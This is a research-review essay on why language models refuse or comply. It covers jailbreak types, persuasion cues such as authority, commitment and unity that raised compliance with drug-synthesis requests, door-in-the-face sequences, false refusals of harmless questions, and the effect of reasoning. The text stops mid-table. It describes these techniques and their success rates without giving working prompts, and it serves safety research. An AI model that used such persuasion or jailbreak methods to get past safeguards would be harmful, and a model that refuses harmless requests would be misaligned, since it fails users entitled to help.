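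A reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' LessWrong forum summary of the work, objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal. If strengthening the refusal signal makes a model say "No" rather than decline to answer, the signal may only encourage words that often appear in refusals. The researchers largely agreed and described the signal as shallow. This doesn't undermine the separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals, and it fits the finding that safety training mostly changes an answer's opening words.

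Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), had found jailbreaks that weakened the harm signal, though the more successful ones did not always weaken it more. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) brought these findings together by comparing three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B. It measured both signals in the prompt, then the harm signal again while the model wrote its answer.

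| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal in prompt | Refusal signal in prompt | Harm signal during answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Reworded request | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Request put into code | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

In the persona jailbreak, the model represented the request as harmful but answered anyway, so it failed to act on what it had recognised. The code jailbreak fits the recognition view best, since the prompt looked much like a harmless one on both measures. The reworded requests produced a strong refusal signal and still got answers, which should not happen if that signal alone decides whether a model refuses.

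In all three cases, the model represented what it was writing as more harmful than an ordinary answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also reports that harm becomes easier to detect further into an answer. This was mainly true in the activations for a marker that normally opens the model's turn, which the researchers inserted partway through the answer. The model may therefore fail to recognise a harmful request only at first, and shallow safety training would explain why it continues once it has information that the answer is harmful.

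Chua and colleagues tried to fix this by training models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, in the prompt and during the answer. The average success rate of four jailbreaks fell by a factor of about 4.7 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.8 in Qwen 2.5 7B, without an increase in false refusals. This suggests that the models already contained much of the information needed to refuse. But the training also included examples of explicit refusals, which may account for part of the improvement.

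### How much the framing of a request matters

Most outside researchers cannot examine the activations of the leading commercial models, but they can change one part of a request and see whether refusals become more or less common. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models for misleading replies to 80 claims, such as that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup or that the Earth is flat. The replies had to change the subject, attack the speaker or point to someone else's wrongdoing. Kanke framed each request in several ways and collected 23,990 answers.

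Averaged over all models and framings, the refusal rate for individual claims ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%. In the two models that refused often, the framing made far more difference than the claim did.

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| For a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| With a stated aim to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| As examples for teaching debate | 0.6% | 0.0% |

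Kanke concludes that refusal depends on surface features of the request rather than on the content of the claim. The comparison is less one-sided than the headline figures suggest, because two of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, refused almost nothing, which pulls the average for every claim towards zero. Among the two models that did refuse, the spread between claims must have been about 22 points.

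The claim also contributes little to what makes these requests objectionable. A dishonest reply about football may be no more acceptable than one about the shape of the Earth, so a careful person might refuse both equally often. By contrast, with the same explicit framing, changing the kind of misleading reply requested could change the refusal rate by more than 80 percentage points, mostly because Claude and GPT-5.5 tended to refuse to attack the speaker.

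A stated purpose is also more than a surface cue, because it can give the model a good reason to refuse, as when someone says they want to manipulate people, or a reason to help, as when someone is teaching debate. The answers reflected this difference, since 89% to 99% of those written for teaching named the misleading technique they were demonstrating. The framings also changed the role, format and stated purpose together, so the study can't show which of these the models responded to. It shows that presentation can almost completely determine whether GPT-5.5 refuses, but not that the model was ignoring the meaning of the request.

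### False refusals

False refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request, are a better test. A model that lacks the capacity to check a request should miss some harmful ones, but it has no obvious reason to refuse a short, easy question about something harmless. A model that relies on cues should miss some harmful requests and also refuse some harmless ones.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed how training can produce such cues. The example answers in safety training usually open with a stock refusal and then explain what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained separate copies of four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 of these safety answers, keeping only the refusal, only the explanation, or both.

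They then tested the models on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. On one set of these, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% after training on the full refusals and 71% after training on the explanations alone. Both versions answered 2% of the harmful requests in one test. In another, the version trained on explanations answered 6%, against 2% for the version trained on full refusals. Training on explanations that named the specific danger raised the share of harmless questions answered to 80%.

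The researchers also removed individual words from harmless questions to see which influenced the model most. Llama 3.1 8B relied mainly on a risky-sounding word in 48 of 79 questions after training on full refusals, and in none after training on explanations alone. In another experiment, they included the stock refusal only for training requests that contained one particular word, such as "steal" or "shoot". Each resulting model answered fewer harmless questions containing its own word than the models trained on other words did, by about 6 to 17 percentage points on average. With 50 questions for each word, the smallest difference is only about three questions, but all five were in the expected direction.

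When every explanation began with the same phrase thanking the user for asking, instead of a refusal, the model answered 44% of the harmless questions, little better than with the full refusals. The wording of the refusals was therefore not the only cause. Any fixed opening seems to make it easier for a model to connect superficial features of a request with a particular type of answer.

Other studies of training support the same conclusion. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how models learn to associate refusal with harmless wording that happens to appear in harmful training examples. The models' internal representations of harmless requests were closer to their representations of this wording when they refused the requests than when they answered them. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training raised the refusal rate for harmless but toxic-sounding prompts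 above 20%, and the tendency appeared early in training. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that use software tools, where warning language can affect whether a model acts even if nothing in the task supports the warning.

One of Kim and Kim's results fits the recognition view less well. If reliance on superficial cues caused both false refusals and compliance with jailbreaks, the training that reduced false refusals should also have made jailbreaks less effective, but it hardly did. Across four sets of jailbreak-style requests, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 21% after training on full refusals and 20% after training on explanations alone. Mistral 7B's rates were 16% and 15%. The cues that cause false refusals may therefore differ from those that jailbreaks avoid. The 256 training examples may also have been too few to teach either version to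 recognise unusual harmful requests.

### Requests that a model has to infer

In their long-context study, Fu and colleagues split the implied requests into pieces that a model had to combine to work out the harmful aim. Without any surrounding text, all 15 models responded safely to every explicit request. When the aim was only implied, they responded safely an average of 52% to 60% of the time, depending on how the pieces fitted together.

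Load could have contributed to this drop, because inferring an aim takes more processing than reading it. But making the inference harder had a much smaller effect than requiring one at all. The simplest version lowered the average from 100% to 60%, and the most demanding lowered it to 52%. Averaged over all the versions, surrounding the pieces with 64,000 tokens of other text reduced safe responses from 55% to 42%, so most of the drop was already present in short prompts.

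Difficulty with the inference is an unlikely cause. When Fu and colleagues implied harmless aims in the same way, GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, correctly inferred at least 95% of them at every length tested. In the longest and most demanding condition, it inferred all of the harmless aims, but only 40% of its responses to harmful ones were safe. The results on harmless aims don't prove that the model combined the harmful pieces without difficulty, but its unsafe responses fulfilled the harmful aim, which would have been very hard to do without understanding the input.

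Either the model failed to recognise the aim as harmful, or it recognised the harm and answered anyway. The first was more common when Fu and colleagues examined the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b, using prompts of 16,000 tokens and the lowest reasoning setting. In 72.7% of its responses, the model combined the pieces without identifying the aim as harmful. In another 20.3%, it gave a warning but complied. The proportions could differ in other models, and a model may have an internal signal of harm that its written reasoning doesn't mention. Zhao and colleagues found such signals in models that gave no outward sign of them.

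Load may still explain some of the failures to recognise harm. Both kinds of failure became less common when the model reasoned for longer, and Fu and colleagues suggest that working out an aim and judging it may compete for a limited amount of reasoning. But the recognition view also predicts this improvement, because longer reasoning might state the aim in plain words and so supply the familiar cue that the original input lacked.

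Further safety training did not solve the problem. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a small reasoning model that other researchers had trained to be safer. Both responded safely to every harmful request that was written out, but gave unsafe responses to 18% and 45% of those that were implied. They also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless requests, up from 1.6% before the extra training. The training made the models much more likely to refuse without making them equally good at telling which requests were harmful.

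### Which predictions the evidence supports

In the table of predictions for refusal as check and refusal as habit, the row on harmful requests that look harmless supports habit most strongly. Models often comply with these requests even when the prompt is short. The row on harmless requests that look harmful also favours habit, although the size of the effect depends heavily on training, and the clearest experiments used small models. Load does not easily explain these two rows together, since the same model can refuse an easy, harmless question and answer a harmful request that takes more work to understand.

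The row on heavy load with plain wording also gives this view some support, since long surrounding text barely changed how most models responded to harmful requests stated outright. Gemini 3 Flash was a clear exception. This is also a weaker test than a demanding second task would be, because a model can largely ignore irrelevant text. The random string that left the refusal signal intact is little evidence about the row on small disruptions, because it did not hide the harmful wording that normally triggers refusal.

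The habit account fits the evidence on thinking time less well. It predicts that more thinking will leave refusals unchanged, or reduce them where there is a good case for agreeing, but longer reasoning made GPT-oss-20b give more safe responses. Refusal in such a model may work as a habit when the input contains a familiar cue, and as a check when the model has to work out what the request means.

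## The view that models reproduce human patterns of compliance

Language models learn from human-written text in which people defer to experts, return favours and hurry to meet deadlines. According to the learned-pattern view, a model picks up these responses along with the language. When a user supplies a familiar social cue, the model tends to respond as a person would, by agreeing. It may do so even when it has enough capacity to process the request and identifies it as one it should refuse.

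Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, call this behaviour "parahuman", meaning that a model acts as if it had human motives, although it has no human biology or experience. In ordinary text, words of agreement often follow a mention of someone's credentials, so mentioning credentials in a prompt might make the model more likely to write words of agreement. Feedback training could strengthen this tendency, because the people who judge a model's answers usually prefer polite and cooperative ones and may also end up rewarding the model for yielding to social pressure. Meincke and colleagues describe this explanation as speculation.

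If the view is right, techniques that work on people should work on models even when the prompt is short and clear. A more demanding prediction is that a model which has learned the pattern well should respond to a technique under the same conditions as people do, because text about people records when they give in.

### Seven principles in 126,000 conversations

The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorts the cues that lead people to agree into seven principles. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal PNAS in May 2026, tested all seven on three reasoning models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers, who included Cialdini, asked the models for help making six regulated substances, each from a different pharmacological category. For each principle,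 they compared prompts containing the cue with control prompts that left it out but were similar in length, tone and context. They ran each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

The cues raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table gives the averages for each principle across the three models.

| Principle | What the cue suggests | Control | With the cue |
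|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already helped with something similar | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | The requester belongs to the same group or family | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Many others do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | An expert is asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | The requester admires the model's work | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The requester has made an effort for the model | 24% | 31% |

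All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. None of the principles involves confusion, distraction or a demanding second task. The capacity view therefore does not readily explain these results, which fit the prediction that social cues can work on a model with spare capacity.

The figures count partial compliance, in which a model named some ingredients but withheld details such as quantities or temperatures, so they overstate how often a user would have received complete instructions. GPT-5 mini did the rating, although it was one of the models under test (Jordan, 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). Its ratings correlated well (about .73) with those of two people who checked 70 conversations (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*), so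 the rating is unlikely to have produced the whole increase.

The researchers also chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. This makes an effect easier to detect, but it means the averages apply to borderline requests. A cue that lowers a model's refusal rate from a half to a third on these requests might have no effect on requests the model always refuses.

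### The earlier pilot

The 2025 pilot suggests that some refusals stay fixed. Meincke and colleagues began with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model that does not reason before answering. In 28,000 conversations, they asked it to insult the user or help make a regulated drug, and the seven principles raised compliance from about 33% to 72%. The increase was only 28 percentage points when they tried five further insults and drugs.

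They then repeated all the tests on the larger GPT-4o, covering 49 combinations of request and principle. In ten of these, the model never complied, with or without the cue. In another 12, it always complied with the control prompt, so the cue could not raise compliance. In the remaining 27, compliance rose from 23% to 33% with the cue.

Persuasion increased compliance by 39 points in the pilot and 16 points in the main study. The researchers describe the newer models as more resistant, but the smaller increase may also reflect different requests, since insulting a willing user is a much milder thing to ask for. The fairest comparison within the pilot is between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on the same requests, and it also shows a smaller effect in the more capable model.

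Meincke and colleagues note that the effects on GPT-4o mini were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments. Under the simplest version of their explanation, the model learned only how often people give in to each cue, so it should respond about as strongly as people do. Feedback training may have exaggerated the pattern, or the prompts may have worked partly for reasons unrelated to social pressure.

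### What changed besides the social cue

The control prompts give some reason to suspect the latter. In the pilot, GPT-4o mini answered the drug question 0.7% of the time in the control for commitment, which was the bare question, and 99.9% of the time in the control for liking, which added friendly remarks but no praise of the model. Neither prompt contained the principle under test. In the main study, compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than the effect of any single principle. Wording that the researchers intended as neutral therefore changed refusals more than most of the persuasion did. The recognition view easily explains this, because the material around the request differed between controls, making it look more or less like the requests that models learn to refuse.

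A matched control removes this problem only if the cue is the sole difference. The match is weakest for commitment, the principle with the largest effect. In the example Meincke and colleagues published, the control is a single request, while the commitment version adds an earlier question that the model has answered in full. The model may comply because it has learned that people like to be consistent, or it may be continuing the pattern of a conversation in which questions of this kind get answers. The average increase in compliance across the other six principles is about 12 percentage points.

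Some cues are also evidence about whether a request is legitimate. An expert is more likely than a stranger to have a proper use for technical knowledge, and a question that many students ask is more likely to be harmless. A model that becomes more willing to help may be drawing a reasonable conclusion from a claim it can't verify. Praise, effort and a deadline are almost no evidence of legitimacy, and they raised compliance by only 7 to 9 points. The reciprocity comparison is especially well controlled, because the user supplied the same material in both versions and only the effort of preparing it differed. These small increases are better evidence for the learned-pattern view than the large ones.

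Unity is harder to classify. Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one of the requests 66% of the time when it came from a family member, compared with 6% when it came from a stranger. A family tie is weak evidence of what someone will do with a dangerous substance. But it may make the exchange look like a private conversation or a piece of fiction, and so unlike the requests in safety training.

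Dolan's article reports an interview with two of the researchers, Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro, who said that telling a model about a survey of people made it more likely to do something, while telling it about a survey of AIs had no effect. Learning from human text would explain the difference, since that text has many examples of people following other people and few of anyone following an AI. However, they gave no figures, and a result from their pilot suggests that citing AIs can have an effect. One of its social-proof prompts cited the behaviour of other language models, and GPT-4o mini complied 95.8% of the time when told that most of those models had complied, compared with 90.4% when told that few had.

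### Social cues where there is nothing to refuse

Refusals make social influence hard to measure, because a cue can work by weakening a safety rule, by making a request look harmless, or by increasing the model's tendency to please the user. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) avoided refusals by giving five open models pairs of harmless but contradictory instructions, such as to argue for remote work and to argue against it. Without any cue, the models tried to follow both instructions in 75% to 97% of cases. The researchers then added a short phrase as a cue before the second instruction and recorded which instruction the model followed. The 400 phrases they used averaged eight words and covered 13 kinds of influence.

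As a control, they put meaningless text of similar length in the same place. This also changed what the models did, but not in the same direction for every model. With the meaningful phrases, all five models followed the second instruction 43% to 233% more often than with the meaningless text. The effect therefore came partly from what the phrases meant, and not only from their drawing attention to one instruction.

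The five models also largely agreed on which kinds of phrase were strongest, with their rankings scoring 0.84 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. One would expect this if models from different developers had learned similar social patterns from similar text. But some of the strongest phrases simply ordered the model to put one instruction first, rather than relying on social pressure. Any system that follows instructions should obey such an order.

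Their ranking is very different from the one for refusals. Reciprocity was among the strongest kinds of influence and social proof among the weakest, whereas in the study of regulated substances reciprocity was among the weakest and social proof was third. Differences in wording could explain this, and both groups of researchers warn that small changes in phrasing matter. At least one of the social-proof phrases mentioned other AI assistants, which would have little effect if Meincke and Shapiro are right about surveys of AIs. Still, anyone who claims that models respond to influence "like people" should specify which principles work best on them, and so far that has varied between experiments.

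### Asking for too much first

The door-in-the-face technique is a harder test of the learned-pattern view because people's response to it is less obvious. A requester makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. In Cialdini's original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller request. The average effect in later research is reliable but small.

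People respond this way only when the same requester makes both requests, without a delay between them, and the second looks like a concession. The technique works better for a good cause. An excessive opening request can make people less willing to agree to the smaller one than if they had heard it alone.

The door-in-the-face technique follows a refused large request with a smaller one, but earlier research on models left out the refusal. According to Jordan, one catalogue of persuasion techniques reduced door-in-the-face to a rewording of a single message, where it worked poorly. In Jordan's September 2026 study, nine models refused a large request before receiving a smaller version of it. The 60 small requests each asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. The large versions demanded a complete ranking, presented as fact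 and with contempt for anyone who disagreed.

Each model received the small request in four conditions: on its own, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, after refusing a large request on an unrelated topic, and after refusing the large version of the same request. Jordan repeated every combination ten times. Two models from other developers judged each answer without seeing what had come before it, and an answer counted as compliance only if both agreed.

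| Model | Small request alone | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After refusing the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
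| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

The figures for unrelated refusals come from a separate set of conversations, where compliance in the repeated conditions was within about two points of the rates shown here.

The technique raised Opus 5's compliance by 36.5 percentage points and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 23.0. These two models had complied at similar rates when given the small request alone, so different starting points don't explain the contrast. Three other Anthropic models also complied significantly more, while Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol complied significantly less. The small changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance.

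Part of Opus 5's gain comes from a different effect. It refused the large request outright in only 57.5% of conversations and often gave part of the ranking in the others. It complied with the small request 42.3% of the time after an outright refusal and at least 97% of the time otherwise. A model that has already given part of a ranking has in effect begun to comply, so its later compliance is closer to commitment than to door-in-the-face. Jordan repeated the comparison using only outright refusals and still found a gain of 27 or 34 points, depending on how the requests were weighted. This restriction can distort the comparison, since requests that provoke an outright refusal may differ from the rest, but the result suggests that partial answers do not explain most of the gain.

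### Why the control conditions matter

The harmless question lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 percentage points on average. If Jordan had compared the technique only with this condition, the technique would have appeared to raise compliance in several models where it had no effect or lowered it. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, complied with the small request 14.2% of the time when it received that request alone, 12.0% after the larger request, and 3.7% after the harmless question.

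In the pique experiments, by contrast, people who exchanged a few words with the requester were more likely to give. One possible reason is that a factual question leads a model to predict more questions with factual answers, so a request for an unsupported opinion does not fit. The effect did not appear with a different set of requests, so it is not a general response to conversation.

Concessions raised compliance in all nine models. The models complied 0.7 to 22.8 percentage points more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated one, and the difference was significant in seven. This is the study's closest match between models and people, since Cialdini's experiment also found that the second request has to be a concession from the first to increase compliance.

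The effect of having refused anything at all varied by model. An unrelated refusal made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more willing to comply, made five models significantly less willing, and had no clear effect on the remaining two. In most models, the concession therefore worked against a tendency to keep refusing. In Haiku 4.5, for example, the concession raised compliance from almost zero to 13.8%, still less than half the rate for the small request alone.

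### Opinions and instructions

Jordan also looked for the effect in requests that models had refused in standard safety tests, leaving out the clearly harmful ones and keeping those that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. None of the six models complied significantly more after refusing a larger version of the request. Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points, but with only 30 requests, that drop could be due to chance.

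The opinion requests were for a judgement, while most of those from the safety tests were for something a person could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send. To find out how much this difference mattered, Jordan rewrote 265 of the requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Models answered 263 of the new versions on every attempt. If the rewriting had made no difference, they would have done so for about 29 by chance.

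The rewriting succeeded where the door-in-the-face sequence had not, but that is not necessarily a safety failure. Explaining how a type of fraud works is often legitimate even when writing the fraudulent message is not, and a careful person might agree to explain the fraud but refuse to write the message. The result shows that these refusals did not depend on the topic alone. It can't show whether the models judged how the answer could be used or responded to the form of the request, because there was no comparison with rewritten requests that still asked for usable content.

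Jordan explains both results by suggesting that a model keeps to the position it took in its previous answer. When the models declined the opinion requests, they nearly always said they lacked the evidence, not that the request was wrong. A model that refuses to present a ranking as fact for that reason can still offer a personal view without contradicting itself, but a model that refuses to write harmful instructions can't supply a shorter version of them without abandoning its reason. The human technique, by contrast, is usually thought to work because people feel they owe the requester a concession in return. Jordan inferred the explanation from the models' behaviour. An attempt to test it by comparing refusals for lack of evidence with moral objections failed because none of the 60 opinion requests drew refusals that the raters agreed were moral objections.

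### What carries over from people

All three models in the study of regulated substances were also among Jordan's nine. Each of them had responded positively to all seven of Cialdini's principles, yet none complied significantly more after a door-in-the-face sequence, and Haiku 4.5 complied much less. The contrast with commitment is particularly informative:

| Model | Change after an earlier request the model had answered | Change after an earlier request the model had refused |
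|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.9 points | −16.0 points |
| GPT-5 mini | +33.1 points | +5.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +59.9 points | −2.2 points |

In people, both sequences raise compliance. A simpler explanation for the models is that they tend to repeat what they have just done, whether answering or refusing. Jordan cites a study of attempted jailbreaks over several turns in which the success rate was 54.7% overall but 6.6% when the model's first response was a refusal. Some of that gap must arise because it is harder to get models to answer more dangerous requests, but other researchers lowered success rates by inserting artificial refusals into the conversation. This tendency would explain the results for the three models in the table without any learning about human favours or obligations. It does not explain why Opus 5 became more willing to help after an unrelated refusal,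 or why compliance dropped after a harmless question that the models had answered.

The comparison is limited because the two studies used different requests. The ranking of principles within a model also depends on how often the model complies without them. Commitment was only the fifth most effective of the seven principles on Haiku 4.5, but judging from the published averages, this model already complied with the control prompt about 80% of the time, so its compliance had little room to rise.

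Other conditions that matter for people seem to matter less for models. Based on meta-analyses of human studies, the door-in-the-face technique should have only a weak effect when requests are written and serve no good cause, yet Opus 5 responded more strongly than the people in Cialdini's field experiment. When Jordan changed only who would benefit from a request, Haiku 4.5 refused the self-serving and socially useful versions about equally often (76.5% and 74.8%). That comparison did not use the door-in-the-face sequence, so a good cause might still strengthen the technique.

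A supporter of the learned-pattern view could say that the models that became less compliant were also behaving like people. Jordan's large requests were extreme, and extreme opening requests can backfire on people. Similarly, Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models comply much less when they notice a persuasion tactic, as people do when they feel manipulated. Detection does not obviously explain Jordan's results, since none of the 5,400 replies to the door-in-the-face sequence mentioned a tactic, though a model could notice one without mentioning it. The greater problem is that the view can explain any result if it counts both a rise and a fall in compliance as human-like. To make it testable, its supporters have to specify beforehand which response people would give.

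This view also has to explain why the direction of the effect depends on the model family. Developers train their models on broadly similar text, so patterns learned from that text should push different models the same way. Geng and colleagues found roughly this when there was nothing to refuse. The difference between Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore more likely comes from how their developers train refusals. A plausible compromise is that models share many responses to social cues, but each developer's safety training determines what happens when such a response conflicts with a refusal.

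### What this implies for disrupt-then-reframe

The evidence so far gives little basis for predicting that disrupt-then-reframe will work on models. Text often shows people deferring to experts and returning favours, and usually makes clear why, but it rarely shows someone agreeing because an odd phrase came just before a reason. A resident who buys note cards after hearing the price in pennies would probably say they bought them for a good cause. Outside psychology books, written accounts of confusing requests are more likely to show people asking what the requester means. A model that learned from such text might ask for clarification or ignore the disruption.

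The reframing is a more familiar kind of cue, and a model could well respond to it alone. That would raise compliance without reproducing the human effect, in which a reason to agree does little unless the disruption comes first. The disruption may also affect models differently, as the meaningless text did in the study by Geng and colleagues, where the effects went in different directions.

Jordan's results suggest that a relationship between two parts of a conversation can carry over from humans to models even when the overall effect does not. A concession increased compliance in all nine models, including those that complied less after the full sequence. Similarly, models might comply more when a disruption comes before a reason than after it, but still less than with a plain request. A result from one model family would not be conclusive for others, and a result from opinion or borderline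 requests would be weak evidence about requests that a model reliably refuses.

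## Whether more reasoning protects refusals

More reasoning should make refusals more reliable if refusal works as a check, but not if it works as a habit. These predictions are easier to test in reasoning models than in people, because a researcher can switch off a model's written reasoning, cut it short or replace it, then give the same model the same request. Such experiments have produced evidence for both predictions.

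### Whether written reasoning is like deliberation

The results bear on the comparison with people only if written reasoning does for a model roughly what effortful thought does for a person. One reason to think it does is that reasoning helps models with tasks that people can't do well on instinct. In a preliminary test for *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) asked six models to count how often a letter appears in a word. The models were right 80.3% of the time with reasoning off and 99.3% with it set to high. Most of the gain came from invented words, whose letter counts the models could not have memorised.

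Written reasoning can also affect whether a model refuses. Yang, Meier and colleagues took 100 harmful requests that a small DeepSeek reasoning model refused, and altered the model's activations along the refusal direction to make it comply. They did this with the original reasoning kept, with no reasoning, and while the model wrote new reasoning. They also gave the new reasoning to the unaltered model.

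| Activations | Written reasoning | Highest compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Original | 0% |
| Altered | Original | 39% |
| Altered | None | 70% |
| Altered | New | 94% |
| Unaltered | New | 48% |

The original reasoning evidently supported the refusals, because the model complied with many more requests without it. The new reasoning weakened them, even in the unaltered model. Neither result would make sense if the reasoning were only commentary on a decision the model had already made. However, the experiment covered only one model and did not test which parts of the reasoning mattered.

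Other evidence suggests that reasoning doesn't correct quick judgements as dual-process theories would predict. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models two versions of 30 decision problems. One version included irrelevant material that tends to sway people, such as an arbitrary number shown before an estimate. This material influenced reasoning models about as much as comparable models that did not reason, and no model reliably became less susceptible as it wrote more.

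This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Of the six biases in the study, only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, affected the models in the same direction as people. Most of the others moved the models' answers the opposite way, so there was no human-like error for reasoning to correct. But anchoring was as strong with the most reasoning as with none.

Kraishan also found that the reasoning setting does not reliably show how much a model reasons. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 on average. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded a limit of 1,024 in 79% of its answers. A study that compares only settings may therefore conclude that more reasoning has no effect when the model did not reason more.

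Written reasoning also differs from human deliberation in what it is about. Much of the training for reasoning rewards correct solutions to problems such as those in mathematics, so a model's reasoning may deal only with how to carry out a request. Like deliberation, written reasoning is extra work that can change an answer, but it does not necessarily include reconsidering whether to help.

### Reasoning that strengthens refusals

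OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to consult a safety policy in their reasoning, a method it calls deliberative alignment. In a 2024 paper of the same name, it reported that the method made models more resistant to jailbreaks and also reduced false refusals, so they had not simply become more cautious. But the training taught the models the policy as well as how to reason about it, so reasoning alone may not explain the improvement.

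In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them against the attacks being tested. As the models reasoned more, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, though with important exceptions. Many of these attacks aimed to cause mistakes in tasks such as arithmetic, not to get past a refusal.

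Newer models show a similar improvement on refusals. According to *Safety Paradox* (2026), a jailbreak's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 99.0% to 33.7% with a low level of reasoning, and the jailbreak never worked on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B at the highest level. It worked about 95% of the time on a third model at every level, but that model wrote only about 120 tokens of reasoning each time, so its results are weak evidence about longer reasoning. *Safety Paradox* attributes the improvement to OpenAI's models using the extra reasoning to state safety policies that the prompt had not mentioned.

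Developers can also train a model to analyse a request before deciding whether to answer it. Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, based such a method on the distinction between quick and deliberate thinking. Their models learned to check the whole prompt for odd phrasing or inconsistencies, then examine any suspicious parts for a hidden purpose. Across four kinds of jailbreak left out of the training, the average success rate against Qwen2.5 7B fell from 92% to 4%.

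Two other methods that train models to reason about safety reduced the rate only to 29% and 48%. A defence that adjusts the model's next-word probabilities, with no added reasoning, reduced it to 10%. Analysing the request may therefore help, but most of the benefit is possible without it. The training examples also paired each analysis with a safe answer, so some of the improvement may come from learning those answers.

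Telling a model to think seems to do much less to restore refusals than the safety reminder that Huang and colleagues inserted into models' reasoning. Kim and Kim added a general cue to reason step by step and found only small, inconsistent changes in false refusals, far too small to offset the effect of training on stock refusals.

Restating part of a prompt might also help. When Kraishan told models to repeat every number in a problem before answering, anchoring weakened on all five problems that tested it. The reduction was only about a tenth and fell just short of statistical significance, but longer reasoning had not reduced anchoring even that much. Restating a harmful request in plain words could similarly supply the cue that its original wording lacked. This is a conjecture, because none of Kraishan's problems called for a refusal.

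### Reasoning that makes agreement more likely

On borderline requests, reasoning can lead models to refuse less. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked models for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, in situations such as competing for a licence that a rival holds. It also included requests unrelated to power that models tend to refuse. Each of eight models was tested on all 768 requests with reasoning off and at two levels of reasoning. On average, the odds of a refusal fell to 0.31 times their value with reasoning off at the lower level, and to 0.21 times that value at the higher one. At those ratios, a model that refused 20% of requests without reasoning would refuse about 7% at the lower level and 5% at the higher one.

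If refusal is a habit, we would expect this drop when there is a good case for agreeing. The power-related requests did not ask for any improper method, so a model that considers such a request may reasonably conclude that it can help. But Martorell and colleagues did not establish which requests a model should refuse, so the drop could include bad decisions as well as good ones.

The effect also varied greatly between models. At the higher level of reasoning, Grok 4.3's refusal rate for requests to take power from someone else was 41 percentage points lower, while three models' rates changed by at most one point. One of the three, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, already refused almost nothing, so its rate could hardly fall. But another, Inkling, had refused about 14% of the power-related requests without reasoning, so its rate could have fallen.

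Reasoning can also change which influences a model responds to. In behavioural economics, a nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people's choices without removing any options. For their main experiment, Halimeh and colleagues built 3,600 agents on six models and had them buy groceries in a simulated online shop, choosing between two products in each of six categories. The shop preselected one product for some agents and labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction for others. The researchers varied which product the nudge favoured, so an agent that ignored it would choose the favoured product half the time.

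| Nudge | Chose the favoured product, no reasoning | Chose the favoured product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
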